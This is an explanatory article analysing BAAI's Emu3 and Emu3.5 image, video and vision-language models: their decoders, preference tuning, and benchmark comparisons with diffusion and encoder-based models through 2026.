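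This decoder is optional, and its main benefit is sharper text. When BAAI encoded and decoded existing pictures, it raised the share of readable medium-sized words from 40% to 53%, and that of small words from 13% to 19%. Since both decoders received identical tokens, the tokens must have contained information about the letters that the ordinary decoder wasn't using. The diffusion decoder also learned what letters usually look like from its earlier training. It did slightly worse on general measures of fidelity, which suggests some of the extra detail is plausible but wrong.

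Diffusion is an optional finishing step for still images, but continuous video requires it because Emu3.5's tokenizer handles only single frames. The model can generate keyframes, such as a cup on a table and then the same cup in someone's hand, but not the movement between them.

A diffusion-based video decoder fills in that movement. BAAI built it from Wan2.2, a 5-billion-parameter video generator, and trained it first on one-second clips and then on clips of two to five seconds. The decoder receives the keyframes' tokens, a marker showing which frames they belong to and, if available, a text description of what happens between them. Two keyframes at 512 × 512 take only 2,048 tokens, whereas Emu3 needed 122,880 for a five-second clip.

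In exchange, BAAI gave up one of Emu3's most distinctive features, its ability to generate motion at 24 frames per second by predicting tokens. In 2024 BAAI's director had said that Emu3 entirely removed the need for diffusion, but in Emu3.5 the transformer plans the scenes and a diffusion model animates them. Emu2 similarly used a diffusion model to draw pictures from the language model's output, although Emu3.5's keyframes specify far more detail than Emu2's 64 vectors per image. The change suggests that generating video token by token at 24 frames per second took more computation than BAAI was willing to use, though this doesn't prove that the approach can't work.

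## How the pictures and videos compare with those of diffusion models

In September 2024, BAAI compared Emu3's pictures with diffusion models' pictures on four automatic benchmarks and in human ratings, and compared their videos on a fifth benchmark. Emu3 beat SDXL, a leading open image generator from 2023, but not the strongest diffusion models of 2024. Part of its lead over SDXL came from how BAAI worded the prompts.

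### Tuning on pictures that people like

Pretraining taught Emu3 to imitate its whole collection, including mediocre pictures, so BAAI continued the training on a better selection, a step it calls quality fine-tuning. It chose pictures by averaging the scores of three programs that predict how much people will like an image. One was LAION's aesthetic predictor, which BAAI had already used to filter the pretraining data. The other two, HPSv2.1 and MPS, learned from people's choices between generated images. BAAI also raised the image size from about 512 × 512 to 720 × 720 pixels, which nearly doubles the number of vision tokens per image, to 8,100. For video, it took clips from high-quality sources and filtered them strictly by resolution and amount of motion.

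During this step, the loss covered only vision tokens. The caption stayed in the sequence, so the model could still use it to predict the picture, but the model was no longer trained to predict the caption itself.

BAAI then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which Stanford researchers devised for language models in 2023. It trains on pairs of outputs, one better and one worse. BAAI collected prompts from users and had the fine-tuned model generate 8 to 10 pictures for each. Three voters scored every picture on its visual appeal and its match to the prompt. For each prompt, BAAI paired the highest-scoring picture with the lowest-scoring one and left out the rest. It kept the tokens the model had originally generated, because decoding a picture into pixels and encoding it again gives slightly different tokens.

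The DPO loss is low when training has made the chosen picture more probable, relative to the rejected one, than it was before. For a prompt c, a chosen picture w and a rejected picture l, it is

loss = −log σ( β · [ log (P(w | c) / P₀(w | c)) − log (P(l | c) / P₀(l | c)) ] )

P is the probability the model in training assigns to the whole picture, and P₀ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy from before DPO. The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A larger β makes the loss fall after smaller departures from the frozen copy.

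At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. A picture's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, so tiny changes to each one add up. Suppose training makes each of the chosen picture's 8,100 tokens 0.1% more probable and each of the rejected picture's tokens 0.1% less probable. The difference between the two logarithms is then about 16.2. With β at 0.1, a common value, σ is 0.83 and the loss drops to 0.18.

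The DPO loss depends only on how the chosen picture's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. Training can therefore make both pictures less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. BAAI added the ordinary cross-entropy loss to the DPO loss, which probably guards against this.

According to *Emu3*, people rated the DPO version higher for both visual quality and prompt following, but most of the automatic scores got worse. FID changed the most, rising from 12.8 to 19.3 (lower is better).

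### Why people and FID can disagree

To calculate FID, a pretrained recognition network first converts every generated picture and every real one into a vector. The software then calculates the mean μ and the covariance Σ of each collection, which describes how the numbers vary together, and combines them:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr, the trace, adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If the vectors had one number each, the formula would reduce to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. FID therefore gets worse when the generated pictures differ from the real ones on average or are less varied.

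BAAI generated pictures for 30,000 captions from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs, many of them snapshots of kitchens, streets and pets. A model that learns to make every kitchen look like one in a magazine produces pictures less like those snapshots, even if people prefer them. BAAI similarly explains the lower scores by saying that its voters cared most about overall beauty.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DPO, however, because BAAI generated the pictures for the plain Emu3 entry at 512 × 512 pixels and those for the DPO entry at 720 × 720. Quality fine-tuning introduced the larger size, so the plain model may not have gone through that step either.

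Even at 12.8, Emu3's FID was worse than the 9.93 of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a much older diffusion model, and the 11.6 of BAAI's own first Emu. It was far better than Chameleon's 26.74. But FID is a poor guide to which pictures people prefer, as Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* illustrates. Visitors to the site see two pictures for the same prompt, without the models' names, and pick one. The votes give each model an Elo rating, as in chess, and on the usual scale a model with rating R₁ should beat one with rating R₂ with probability

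1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a rating of 455, the lowest of all 165 entries. SDXL has 677, which implies that people would prefer it to Stable Diffusion 1.5 about 78% of the time. BAAI's own voters preferred Emu3 to SDXL. So a model can have a better FID than Emu3 and still make pictures that few people would choose.

### How much the prompts mattered

GenEval, a narrower test than FID, checks whether a picture matches its prompt. Each short prompt describes one or two objects, sometimes with a number, a colour or a position, as in "a photo of a dog right of a bench". Software detects the objects in the generated picture and checks these details. The score is the average success rate over six categories.

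Emu3's headline GenEval score is 0.66, compared with 0.67 for OpenAI's DALL-E 3, both with rewritten prompts. BAAI had GPT-4V expand each prompt into a longer description because Emu3 does worse with short prompts. With the original prompts, Emu3 scored 0.54, compared with 0.55 for SDXL and 0.74 for Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3).

| GenEval category | Emu3, original prompts | Emu3, rewritten prompts | SDXL | DALL-E 3, rewritten prompts | SD3 |
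|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Two objects | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Counting | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Position | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Colours of two objects | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| **Overall** | **0.54** | **0.66** | **0.55** | **0.67** | **0.74** |

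Rewriting the prompts helped most with position and with giving two objects different colours. For "a dog right of a bench", the rewriter can describe a bench on the left side of the picture and a dog sitting on the grass to its right. With rewriting, Emu3 had the best position score in the table. People who use Emu3 with a rewriter get this benefit, so 0.66 is a fair score for the combination. But it doesn't show that Emu3 beats SDXL, because SDXL didn't get rewritten prompts. SDXL might have gained less from them, since its CLIP text encoders cut off prompts after 77 tokens.

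T2I-CompBench checks whether a picture gives the right colour, shape and texture to the right object, by having another AI model answer questions about the picture. Here too, Emu3 did better with rewritten prompts, scoring higher than SDXL on all three properties. With the original prompts, it scored lower than SDXL on colour (0.61 against 0.64) and shape (0.47 against 0.54), and higher only on texture (0.62 against 0.56).

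The best evidence that Emu3 follows instructions better than SDXL comes from DPG-Bench, whose prompts are already long and detailed. Again a separate model answers questions about the picture, and the score is out of 100. Emu3 scored 80.6, compared with 74.65 for SDXL. Emu3's score rose to 81.6 after DPO, the main exception to the fall in automatic scores. DALL-E 3 (83.5), SD3 Medium (84.08) and the diffusion model Playground v3 (87.04) all scored higher than Emu3.

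BAAI also had three people rate each model's pictures for 100 prompts, and combined visual quality and prompt following into one score. Emu3 scored above SDXL and about level with DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 5.2. These ratings are closer than any automatic score to what users care about, but 100 prompts is a small sample. If two equally good models were compared on 100 prompts, one would win 55 or more by chance over a third of the time. The test is therefore better evidence for a clear lead over SDXL than for equality with DALL-E 3.

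### Videos with much motion but less accurate actions

For video, BAAI used VBench, which measures 16 qualities of clips generated from text. Some concern the clip itself, such as whether it moves smoothly and the subject keeps its appearance, and others concern how well it matches the prompt, such as whether the right objects appear. VBench combines them into a total out of 100, with four-fifths of the weight on the first group.

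Emu3's total was 80.96, fifth among the 14 models in BAAI's table. All the others were diffusion models.

| Model | Total | Amount of motion | Human action | Several objects | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-3 (Runway) | 82.32 | 60.14 | 96.40 | 53.64 | 54.57 |
| Kling, July 2024 (Kuaishou) | 81.85 | 46.94 | 93.40 | 68.05 | 50.86 |
| CogVideoX-5B (open) | 81.61 | 70.97 | 99.40 | 62.11 | 53.20 |
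| Emu3 | 80.96 | 79.27 | 77.71 | 44.64 | 37.11 |
| OpenSora 1.2 (open) | 79.76 | 42.39 | 91.20 | 51.83 | 42.44 |

By BAAI's own figures, Emu3 scored below Kling and Gen-3 and above OpenSora 1.2, with each gap less than 1.5 points. At least one news report, however, said that Emu3 had beaten Kling and Gen-3.

The models differ much more on the separate measures than in their total scores. "Amount of motion" is the share of clips with substantial movement, which software estimates from optical flow. Emu3 scored highest of all 14 models on this measure. That is impressive in one respect, because a generator can score well for smoothness by hardly moving anything. Runway's older Gen-2 had the best smoothness score, 99.58, but only 18.89 for amount of motion. Emu3 scored 98.93 for smoothness with a motion score four times as high. The network that BAAI used to reduce flicker presumably helped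 with smoothness.

Emu3 scored 77.71 on "human action", the lowest in the table by more than eight points. For this measure, a recognition program checks whether the person in the clip does what the prompt describes. Emu3 was also second from last on generating the right scene, but second best on placing objects correctly relative to each other. Prompt-related measures make up only a fifth of the total score, so a model can fail to show the requested action in many clips and still rank near the top.

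### How fair the comparison was

BAAI generated and scored Emu3's pictures but took the other models' scores from earlier papers, which can use different settings. For example, one score measures how well pictures match their captions. BAAI computed it from 30,000 pictures for Emu3, while the DALL-E scores come from 4,096 pictures.

The models also differed in size. Emu3 has 8 billion parameters, while the part that removes noise has 2.6 billion in SDXL and less than one billion in Stable Diffusion 1.5. SD3 is a closer match, since the version that scored 0.74 on GenEval also has about 8 billion parameters. It scored well above Emu3, whether Emu3 had the original prompts or the rewritten ones.

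BAAI's choice of SDXL as the main rival also favored Emu3. SDXL was 14 months old when BAAI released the preprint. FLUX.1, a stronger open family of image generators, came out in August 2024, too late for many comparisons that autumn, and BAAI's benchmark tables don't include it. FLUX.1 [dev]'s rating of 841 on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard implies that people would choose its picture over SDXL's 72% of the time.

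BAAI also did not match the models' training data or computing power. If Emu3 beats SDXL, the reason could be next-token prediction, but it could also be better captions, more parameters or a longer training run. To isolate the method, researchers would have to train a diffusion model and a token model of the same size on the same pictures with the same amount of computation. The results are still evidence against the sceptics of 2023 on one point, because they show that a model with no diffusion generator and no text encoder could make pictures about as good as a popular diffusion model's, which Chameleon had not managed a few months earlier.

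### Emu3.5 against Google's image model

BAAI released Emu3.5 in October 2025 and compared it with a much stronger rival, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana), released two months earlier.

BAAI also changed its tuning for Emu3.5. After fine-tuning the model on examples, it used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates eight outputs per prompt and the software makes those with above-average scores more probable. The scores came mainly from programs, whereas people had provided them for Emu3's DPO. The programs included a CLIP-based measure of how well the picture matches the text, an aesthetic predictor, and text-recognition software that checks the spelling of words in the picture. BAAI scaled each score to a range from 1 to 10, and the average rose from about 4.5 to more than 7.1 during training.

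Emu3.5 reached 0.86 on GenEval and 88.26 on DPG-Bench, compared with 0.66 and 80.6 for Emu3. (*Emu3.5* lists Emu3's scores at 720 × 720 pixels, but BAAI originally obtained them at 512 × 512.) The newer model has four times as many parameters, a different tokenizer and far more training data, and it was also trained with reinforcement learning, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

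BAAI reports that Emu3.5 also beat Gemini 2.5 Flash Image on a range of other tests:

| Test | Task | Emu3.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneIG, English | following prompts, text, reasoning, style and variety | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| LongText-Bench, English | writing long passages in a picture | 0.976 | 0.869 |
| LongText-Bench, Chinese | the same in Chinese | 0.928 | 0.326 |
| CVTG-2K | writing two to five separate texts in a picture | 0.912 | 0.736 |
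| ImgEdit | editing a picture on instruction | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| GEdit-Bench | editing a picture on instruction | 7.59 | 7.10 |
| OmniContext | putting given people and objects into new pictures | 8.82 | 7.84 |
| ICE-Bench | 31 kinds of creation and editing | 0.637 | 0.631 |

The model's clearest lead over diffusion models is in rendering text inside pictures. This is striking because turning pictures into tokens damages small letters most. BAAI had trained the tokenizer on many pictures full of text and rewarded correct spelling during reinforcement learning. Because the reward resembled the tests, it may have raised the scores more than it improved text rendering in ordinary use.

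Emu3.5's whole lead over Gemini on OneIG's English test also comes from writing text in images. The overall score is the average of five parts, and without the part for text, Gemini would be slightly ahead, at 0.464 to 0.456. On the Chinese version, BAAI lists Gemini's overall score as 0.337. That looks like a copying error, because Gemini's five parts in the same table average 0.405 and another model, HiDream, also has a score of 0.337. Emu3.5 scored 0.529, so it would be ahead of Gemini with either figure. Alibaba's Qwen-Image had the best score, 0.548.

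BAAI also compared the two models on longer tasks that mix text and pictures, with ChatGPT as the judge:

| Task | Emu3.5 wins | Ties | Gemini wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrated stories | 49.2% | 10.3% | 40.5% |
| Step-by-step visual instructions | 51.5% | 9.5% | 39.0% |
| Exploring a scene | 65.5% | 0.0% | 34.5% |
| Showing the stages of a robot's task | 67.1% | 2.4% | 30.5% |

These results are weaker evidence of general picture quality than the short tests are. BAAI had fine-tuned Emu3.5 on between 200,000 and 973,000 examples of each task and took some of the test cases from the same sources as the training data. Gemini may never have seen tasks in these formats. BAAI considers the new abilities "under-evaluated" and says it hopes to add systematic tests with human judges.

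### The leading generators in late 2026

All these scores are now out of date. On a version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard that includes models from September 2026, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst is first with a rating of 1,195. Fernandez (2026), in *Meilleurs générateurs d'images par IA*, gives 1,222 for the same model on 30 October. Based on the 1,195 rating, people would prefer its pictures to those of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, now rated 986, about 77% of the time, to DALL-E 3's 92% of the time and to SDXL's 95% of the time.

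The order below first place depends on who is voting and on what. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports that the model placed second in August on Arena, another site with blind votes. The same model is fifth on the Artificial Analysis board. In a test described by Rebules in *Best AI Image Models 2026* (2026), 13 production professionals found no single best model. Obvious failures, such as drawing four objects when the prompt asks for five, had become less common among the best generators, so the choice depended more on the job. A test like GenEval, which checks for exactly those failures, is therefore becoming less useful for comparing such models.

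The Artificial Analysis board doesn't include any of the Emu models, so Emu3.5's place among these generators is unknown. Its benchmark scores can't settle the question, because models with similar scores can get very different results in blind votes. On TIIF, a test of following instructions, BAAI reports 66.5 for DeepSeek's token-based Janus-Pro and 67.3 for the diffusion model FLUX.1 [pro] on short prompts. In the blind votes, Janus-Pro is rated 532 and FLUX.1 [pro] 890, which implies that people would choose FLUX.1 89% of the time. Some token-based models do better than Janus-Pro. ByteDance's Infinity, which BAAI also classes as autoregressive, is rated 874, higher than FLUX.1 [dev].

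Companies disclose little about how the leading image generators work, so their ranking doesn't settle whether predicting tokens or removing noise is the better method. BAAI's tables list OpenAI's GPT Image 1 with the diffusion models, but it is based on GPT-4o's image generator, which OpenAI said in March 2025 was autoregressive. OpenAI did not say whether later versions kept this design. *a new top banana* (2026), an unofficial account on a Duke University blog, describes GPT Image 2 as using a language model to plan the layout and wording before it draws. If that is right, OpenAI has built in a more capable form of the help that Emu3 got from its prompt rewriter, which nearly tripled Emu3's score for position.

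Video generation has advanced even further beyond Emu3, which made silent five-second clips. By November 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026), buyers expected sound, clips usually ran for 15 to 30 seconds, and a model with downloadable weights was among the top three in blind votes.

Several of the strongest video generators are Chinese, but the rankings disagree about their order. In the Arena votes for 9 to 15 November, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) puts ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 sixth and seventh, just ahead of Alibaba's Wan 3.0. On the Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE, which tests turning a still picture into a video, Wan 3.0 scored 66.63 in October and Seedance 2.5 scored 64.63. MiniMax's H3 led with 71.46, and Kling V3 Pro, a successor to the Kling model in BAAI's 2024 table, scored 64.06. According to 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026), SuperCLUE gave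 some models, including Seedance 2.5, zero points for tasks that their content rules or length limits prevented them from completing. Wan 3.0 belongs to the same family as Wan2.2, the diffusion model from which BAAI built Emu3.5's video decoder.

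## Answering questions about images without a separate vision encoder

Emu3 answers a question about an image by continuing a sequence of tokens, as it does when it generates an image. The image's tokens come first, then the question, and the model predicts the answer. In most rival systems of 2024, a pretrained vision encoder extracted much of the image's content before the language model received it. Emu3's transformer has to extract that content from the image tokens itself.

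### One question in both designs

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a green bus outside a café and asks what the bus is standing in front of. In LLaVA-1.5, software shrinks the photo to 336 × 336 pixels, and CLIP's image encoder divides it into 576 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. The encoder is a transformer, so each patch's vector can combine information from all the patches. By the last layers, the vector for a patch of green paint also reflects the wheels below and the windows above. A small adapter then passes the 576 vectors to the language model, which has already learned about buses and cafés from text and mainly has to learn which image vectors go with which words.

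Emu3's tokenizer turns the same photo, at 512 × 512 pixels, into 4,096 codes, and the transformer looks up each code in its embedding table. The green paint might be code 7,310, which has the same embedding whether the green belongs to a bus, a hedge or a traffic light. Only the transformer's layers can combine the codes into a representation of a bus, and they use the same parameters that process language.

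The two designs start so differently because their developers trained the visual part for different tasks. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, so it gives buses similar vectors whatever their colour or angle. Emu3's tokenizer learned to reproduce pixels. If a bus moves three pixels to the left, its edges fall differently within the 8 × 8 regions and many of the codes can change, though the answer to a question about the image stays the same. Emu3 has to learn from examples that all these patterns mean "bus". *Autoregressive Semantic Visual Reconstruction Helps VLMs Understand Better* (2025) calls the pixel-trained kind an appearance tokenizer and the text-aligned kind a semantic tokenizer.

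CLIP's patches also exchange information in both directions, while each Emu3 token can use only earlier tokens. This difference seems to matter less. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares encoder-free models trained with each approach. The models limited to earlier tokens needed about 1% more computation on average to reach the same loss on image-text data, although the gap grew with scale.

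Pixel tokens may preserve the shapes of letters better than CLIP's features do. Captions rarely include the small text in a picture, so CLIP's training does little to reward preserving those shapes. The tokenizer's training does reward it, as long as the letters are large enough.

### Tuning a separate chat model

Pretraining had taught Emu3 to write captions, but it still had to learn to answer questions. In the first of two tuning steps described in *Emu3*, BAAI trained the model on a mix of image-to-text examples and pure text, which presumably kept its language skills from deteriorating. BAAI computed the loss only on text tokens and resized every image to an area of about 512 × 512 pixels.

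In the second step, BAAI trained the model on question-and-answer pairs, a subset of the dataset built for a rival model, LLaVA-OneVision. Images between 512 × 512 and 1024 × 1024 pixels kept their size, and BAAI resized smaller or larger ones to the nearest limit.

An image at the upper limit takes 16,384 vision tokens, four times as many as in the first step. This resolution is still barely enough for documents. A scanned A4 page with the same area is about 861 pixels wide, so lower-case letters in 10-point type are roughly 7 pixels high, shorter than one of the tokenizer's regions.

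The resulting chat model is separate from the image generator, so the preprint's question-answering and image-generation scores don't show how well one tuned model would do both jobs.

### Scores against LLaVA-1.6

BAAI mainly compared its chat model with the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6. The last column of the table below shows which models were trained on images from a dataset related to the test.

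| Test | Subject | Emu3 | LLaVA-1.6 | Related training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | school science | 89.2 | 70.2 | Emu3 |
| OCRBench | reading text (out of 1,000) | 687 | 532 | neither |
| ChartQA | charts | 68.6 | 54.8 | both |
| InfoVQA | infographics | 43.8 | 37.1 | Emu3 |
| SEED-Bench | general multiple choice | 68.2 | 64.7 | neither |
| AI2D | diagrams | 70.0 | 66.6 | both |
| DocVQA | scanned documents | 76.3 | 74.4 | both |
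| TextVQA | text in photographs | 64.7 | 64.9 | neither |
| RealWorldQA | everyday scenes | 57.4 | 57.8 | neither |
| POPE | whether an object is present | 85.2 | 86.5 | neither |
| MMMU | university-level questions | 31.6 | 35.1 | neither |
| GQA | objects and their relations | 60.3 | 64.2 | both |
| VQAv2 | everyday photographs | 75.1 | 81.8 | both |
| MM-Vet | open-ended questions | 37.2 | 43.9 | neither |
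| MMBench | general multiple choice | 58.5 | 67.4 | neither |

Emu3 leads on seven tests and trails on eight. Neither model had related training data for eight of the tests, and Emu3 leads on only two of those, OCRBench and SEED-Bench. Its largest lead is on ScienceQA, where only Emu3 had related training data.

BAAI's claim that Emu3 beats LLaVA-1.6 rests on an average over twelve of these tests. With OCRBench rescaled to 100, Emu3 averages 62.1 and LLaVA-1.6 averages 61.7. Without OCRBench, LLaVA-1.6 would lead by 62.5 to 61.5. However, the three tests BAAI left out of the average, ScienceQA, DocVQA and InfoVQA, all favour Emu3, so BAAI did not pick the most flattering set.

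Emu3 did best on questions about text, charts and diagrams. That fits the idea that pixel tokens preserve fine detail, but the charts and text-heavy images in the pretraining data could also explain it. The weak MMMU score may have as much to do with language as with vision, since LLaVA-1.6 was built on Vicuna, an existing language model, while Emu3 learned language from scratch alongside images and video.

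LLaVA-1.6 dates from January 2024 and was no longer the strongest model of its size when the Emu3 preprint appeared that September. LLaVA-OneVision had come out a month earlier. *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists LLaVA-OneVision's scores as 48.8 on MMMU, 66.3 on RealWorldQA, 80.0 on ChartQA and 87.5 on DocVQA. These are 9 to 17 points above Emu3's, even though Emu3's chat model was trained on part of the question collection used for LLaVA-OneVision.

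Emu3 did much better than other models without a pretrained encoder. It beat both EVE-7B and Fuyu-8B on MMBench, where they scored 52.3 and 10.7. EVE-7B was slightly ahead on VQAv2 and GQA, but Emu3 beat it by 11 points on SEED-Bench and 8 on TextVQA.

### What a pretrained encoder contributes

BAAI's comparison can't isolate the encoder's effect, because the models also differ in their data and language training. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) trained the same 323-million-parameter language model twice, once with vectors from a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder and once with raw pixel patches passed through a single linear layer. They then measured how well each version predicted a text paired with the real image, the same image with its patches shuffled, or a plain grey rectangle.

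On answers about documents, the version with the encoder ranked the correct digit first 62% of the time using only the surrounding text, with a grey rectangle in place of the image, and 90% of the time with the real image. For encoder-free models of four sizes, the real image added only 2 to 3 points. But when the image patches were shuffled, the versions with and without the encoder had nearly the same loss on five of six kinds of image. The encoder's advantage was therefore in recognizing how the parts of an image fit together, especially when reading text, which depends on the order of the letters.

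The team tried three substitutes for the encoder: twice as much training on text in images, smaller patches, and a copy of the encoder's architecture with random weights. None helped the model read text in images, although the run with random weights lasted only 8 billion tokens.

Larger public models have learned the skill without an encoder. The team's measure of it is the increase in loss when the patches are shuffled, which can be converted into a ratio of probabilities. With the patches of a document in the right order, the correct text token was typically this much more probable:

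| Models | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The team's encoder-free models | 1.04 to 1.07 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.2 |
| The team's model with SigLIP 2 | 2.0 |
| Public encoder-free models (Gemma 4 12B, NEO, Mono-InternVL) | 1.7 to 2.1 |
| Recent public models with an encoder | 1.9 to 2.3 |

LLaVA-1.5's low figure is a reminder that a pretrained encoder doesn't guarantee good reading, especially one that sees the whole page at 336 pixels.

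Researchers disagree about how much training encoder-free models need to catch up with encoder-based ones. Chen's team compared the two kinds of model at 11 sizes. At the largest compute budget they fitted, the encoder-free models needed about 1.6 times as much computation to reach the same loss on image-text data, but the gap was closing. By extrapolation, they predict that it will disappear at around 10²² operations, roughly a thousandth of what a recent flagship model uses in pretraining. They expect encoder-free models to catch up first on science questions and charts, and much later on screenshots, text in images and captions.

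Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) found less favorable results in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*. They trained every part of every model from scratch and included the encoder's pretraining in the total compute, which went up to 2.9 × 10²² operations. At every size, the encoder-free models answered visual questions less well than the models with an encoder, and the gap was largest for questions about text and charts. Adding 0.4 billion parameters to the encoder-free language model, as many as the encoder had, didn't close the gap.

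These results are less contradictory than they look. Chen's forecast counts only the computation used on image-text data, which made up 30% of Brown's mixture. Brown's largest run therefore used about 0.9 × 10²² operations on such data, which is close to the predicted crossover. The forecast is also about loss, and Ge's team found that an encoder-free model's loss can fall a long way while the model learns almost nothing from the image.

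Brown's team also found that an encoder trained from random weights together with the language model did just as well as a pretrained one. The benefit came from having parameters reserved for vision, which worked equally well inside the language model's early layers. Emu3 has such parameters only in its tokenizer, and BAAI fixed them before training the transformer, so training on questions about images never adjusted them.

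### Whether pixel-trained tokens limit understanding

According to the survey *From Principles to Applications* (2025), DeepSeek found while developing its Janus models that understanding was significantly worse with an ordinary visual tokenizer than with a specialised semantic one. The cause could be the training on pixels or the conversion to discrete tokens, and later work mostly points to the pixel training.

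Several teams kept discrete tokens but made them capture more of an image's meaning. *TokLIP* (2025) adds a pretrained CLIP model on top of a visual tokenizer and, after training on 80 million image-text pairs, reports results competitive with models that use CLIP's continuous vectors. *VQRAE* (2025) quantizes the features of a pretrained encoder, and its tokenizer outperformed others designed for both understanding and generating images when each was trained with LLaVA-1.5's method. *AToken* (2025) trained a tokenizer for both reconstruction and meaning, and it recognised images with the same 82.2% accuracy after quantization as before.

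To test how many bits a token needs, Zou's team quantized the features of one pretrained encoder with different numbers of codes per patch and trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter language model on each version. The model averaged 51.2 over eight tests with one 14-bit code per patch, 59.8 with two codes and 64.0 with eight. With sixteen codes and the team's own quantization method, it averaged 65.3, slightly above the 64.6 for the original continuous features. Reading text in images improved most, with the OCRBench score rising from 367 to 663.

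Surprisingly, accuracy in reproducing the features was a poor predictor of understanding. Zou and colleagues dropped four of the codes from an eight-code version, including the one with the coarsest information. The remaining four had nine times the reconstruction error of the single-code version, yet scored 60.7 against its 51.2. A language model uses tokens only as labels, so it can work with any set that distinguishes what matters.

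The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter model at a much larger scale:

| Test | Emu3's chat model (2024) | Zou and colleagues (2026) | Qwen3-VL-8B, continuous features (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 31.6 | 64.3 | 69.6 |
| RealWorldQA | 57.4 | 72.0 | 71.5 |
| OCRBench | 687 | 867 | 896 |
| ChartQA | 68.6 | 83.9 | 89.6 |
| DocVQA | 76.3 | 95.4 | 96.1 |

Discrete tokens can carry nearly all the information a good vision-language model needs. But these tokens come from a pretrained vision encoder, and the language model was Qwen3-8B, so the result doesn't support leaving the encoder out. The experiments also covered only image understanding, and tokens that work well for answering questions may work poorly for generating images. BAAI tried a compromise in Emu3.5, whose tokenizer learned partly from SigLIP's features.

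### Whether generating images improves understanding

So far, several controlled studies, among them *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, have found that learning to understand images helps a model generate them, while more training in generation doesn't reliably help understanding. One attraction of a unified model is that the benefit might go both ways. A model that can draw a bicycle has presumably learned how the parts fit together, which should help it answer questions about bicycles.

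Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *UMM-JEPA*, suspected that the fault lay in what the models learned to generate. They started each of their models from the same 1.7-billion-parameter language model. Most also received images through SigLIP 2. One of these learned only to understand images, one also learned to predict discrete visual codes, and one learned to predict SigLIP 2's features for the image. The scores are averages over nine tests of detailed skills such as reading, counting and locating objects:

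| Model | After pretraining | After tuning on questions |
|---|---|---|
| No pretrained encoder, understanding only | 19.7 | 20.2 |
| Understanding only | 45.7 | 54.7 |
| Also predicts discrete codes | 51.8 | 55.4 |
| Also predicts SigLIP 2 features | 53.8 | 58.4 |

Learning to predict codes helped, but most of the benefit disappeared once all the models were trained to answer questions. Predicting semantic features gave a more lasting benefit. The encoder-free model performed far worse than the others throughout, as the results of Ge and colleagues would suggest for a model with only 45 billion tokens of multimodal training.

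The effect also depends on which parameters the two skills share. In *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) trained models on understanding, generation or both. When all tokens passed through the same layers, as in Emu3, joint training slightly improved understanding but made the generated images worse. When image tokens had their own layers, the generated images improved but understanding got worse, and the average score on reading tests fell from 66.8 to 62.1. Both skills held up when only the image being generated had separate layers. These models generated pixels with a diffusion-type method, so the results may not carry over fully to discrete tokens.

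Models don't easily transfer facts between the two skills either. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) reports that models that learned the appearance of fictional things by generating pictures of them could draw much that they couldn't state in text. In the other direction, *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that teaching a model a changed fact through questions left its pictures nearly unchanged.

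More specialised training has had better results. *Generation Enhances Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models via Multi-Representation Generation* (2026) improved understanding by having models generate other versions of the input image, such as depth maps. *Generation as Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) uses generation only during training, in a separate branch, so it adds no computation when the model answers questions.

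BAAI did not publish a comparison between Emu3 and the same model pretrained without the loss on vision tokens. That comparison would show whether learning to predict vision tokens affects how well the model answers questions about images.

### Encoder-free models in 2026

The best evidence that a strong model can do without a vision encoder is the 12-billion-parameter model in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the only encoder-free model in its family. It cuts the image into patches of 48 × 48 pixels and feeds them to the language model through one matrix multiplication, with the position of each patch added.

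| Test | Gemma 4 12B, no encoder | Gemma 4 26B-A4B, encoder | Gemma 4 E4B, encoder | Gemma 3 27B, encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU Pro (a harder MMMU) | 69.1 | 73.8 | 52.6 | 49.7 |
| MATH-Vision | 79.7 | 82.4 | 59.5 | 46.0 |
| InfoVQA | 88.4 | 89.3 | 70.0 | 70.6 |
| OmniDocBench errors (lower is better) | 0.164 | 0.149 | 0.181 | 0.365 |

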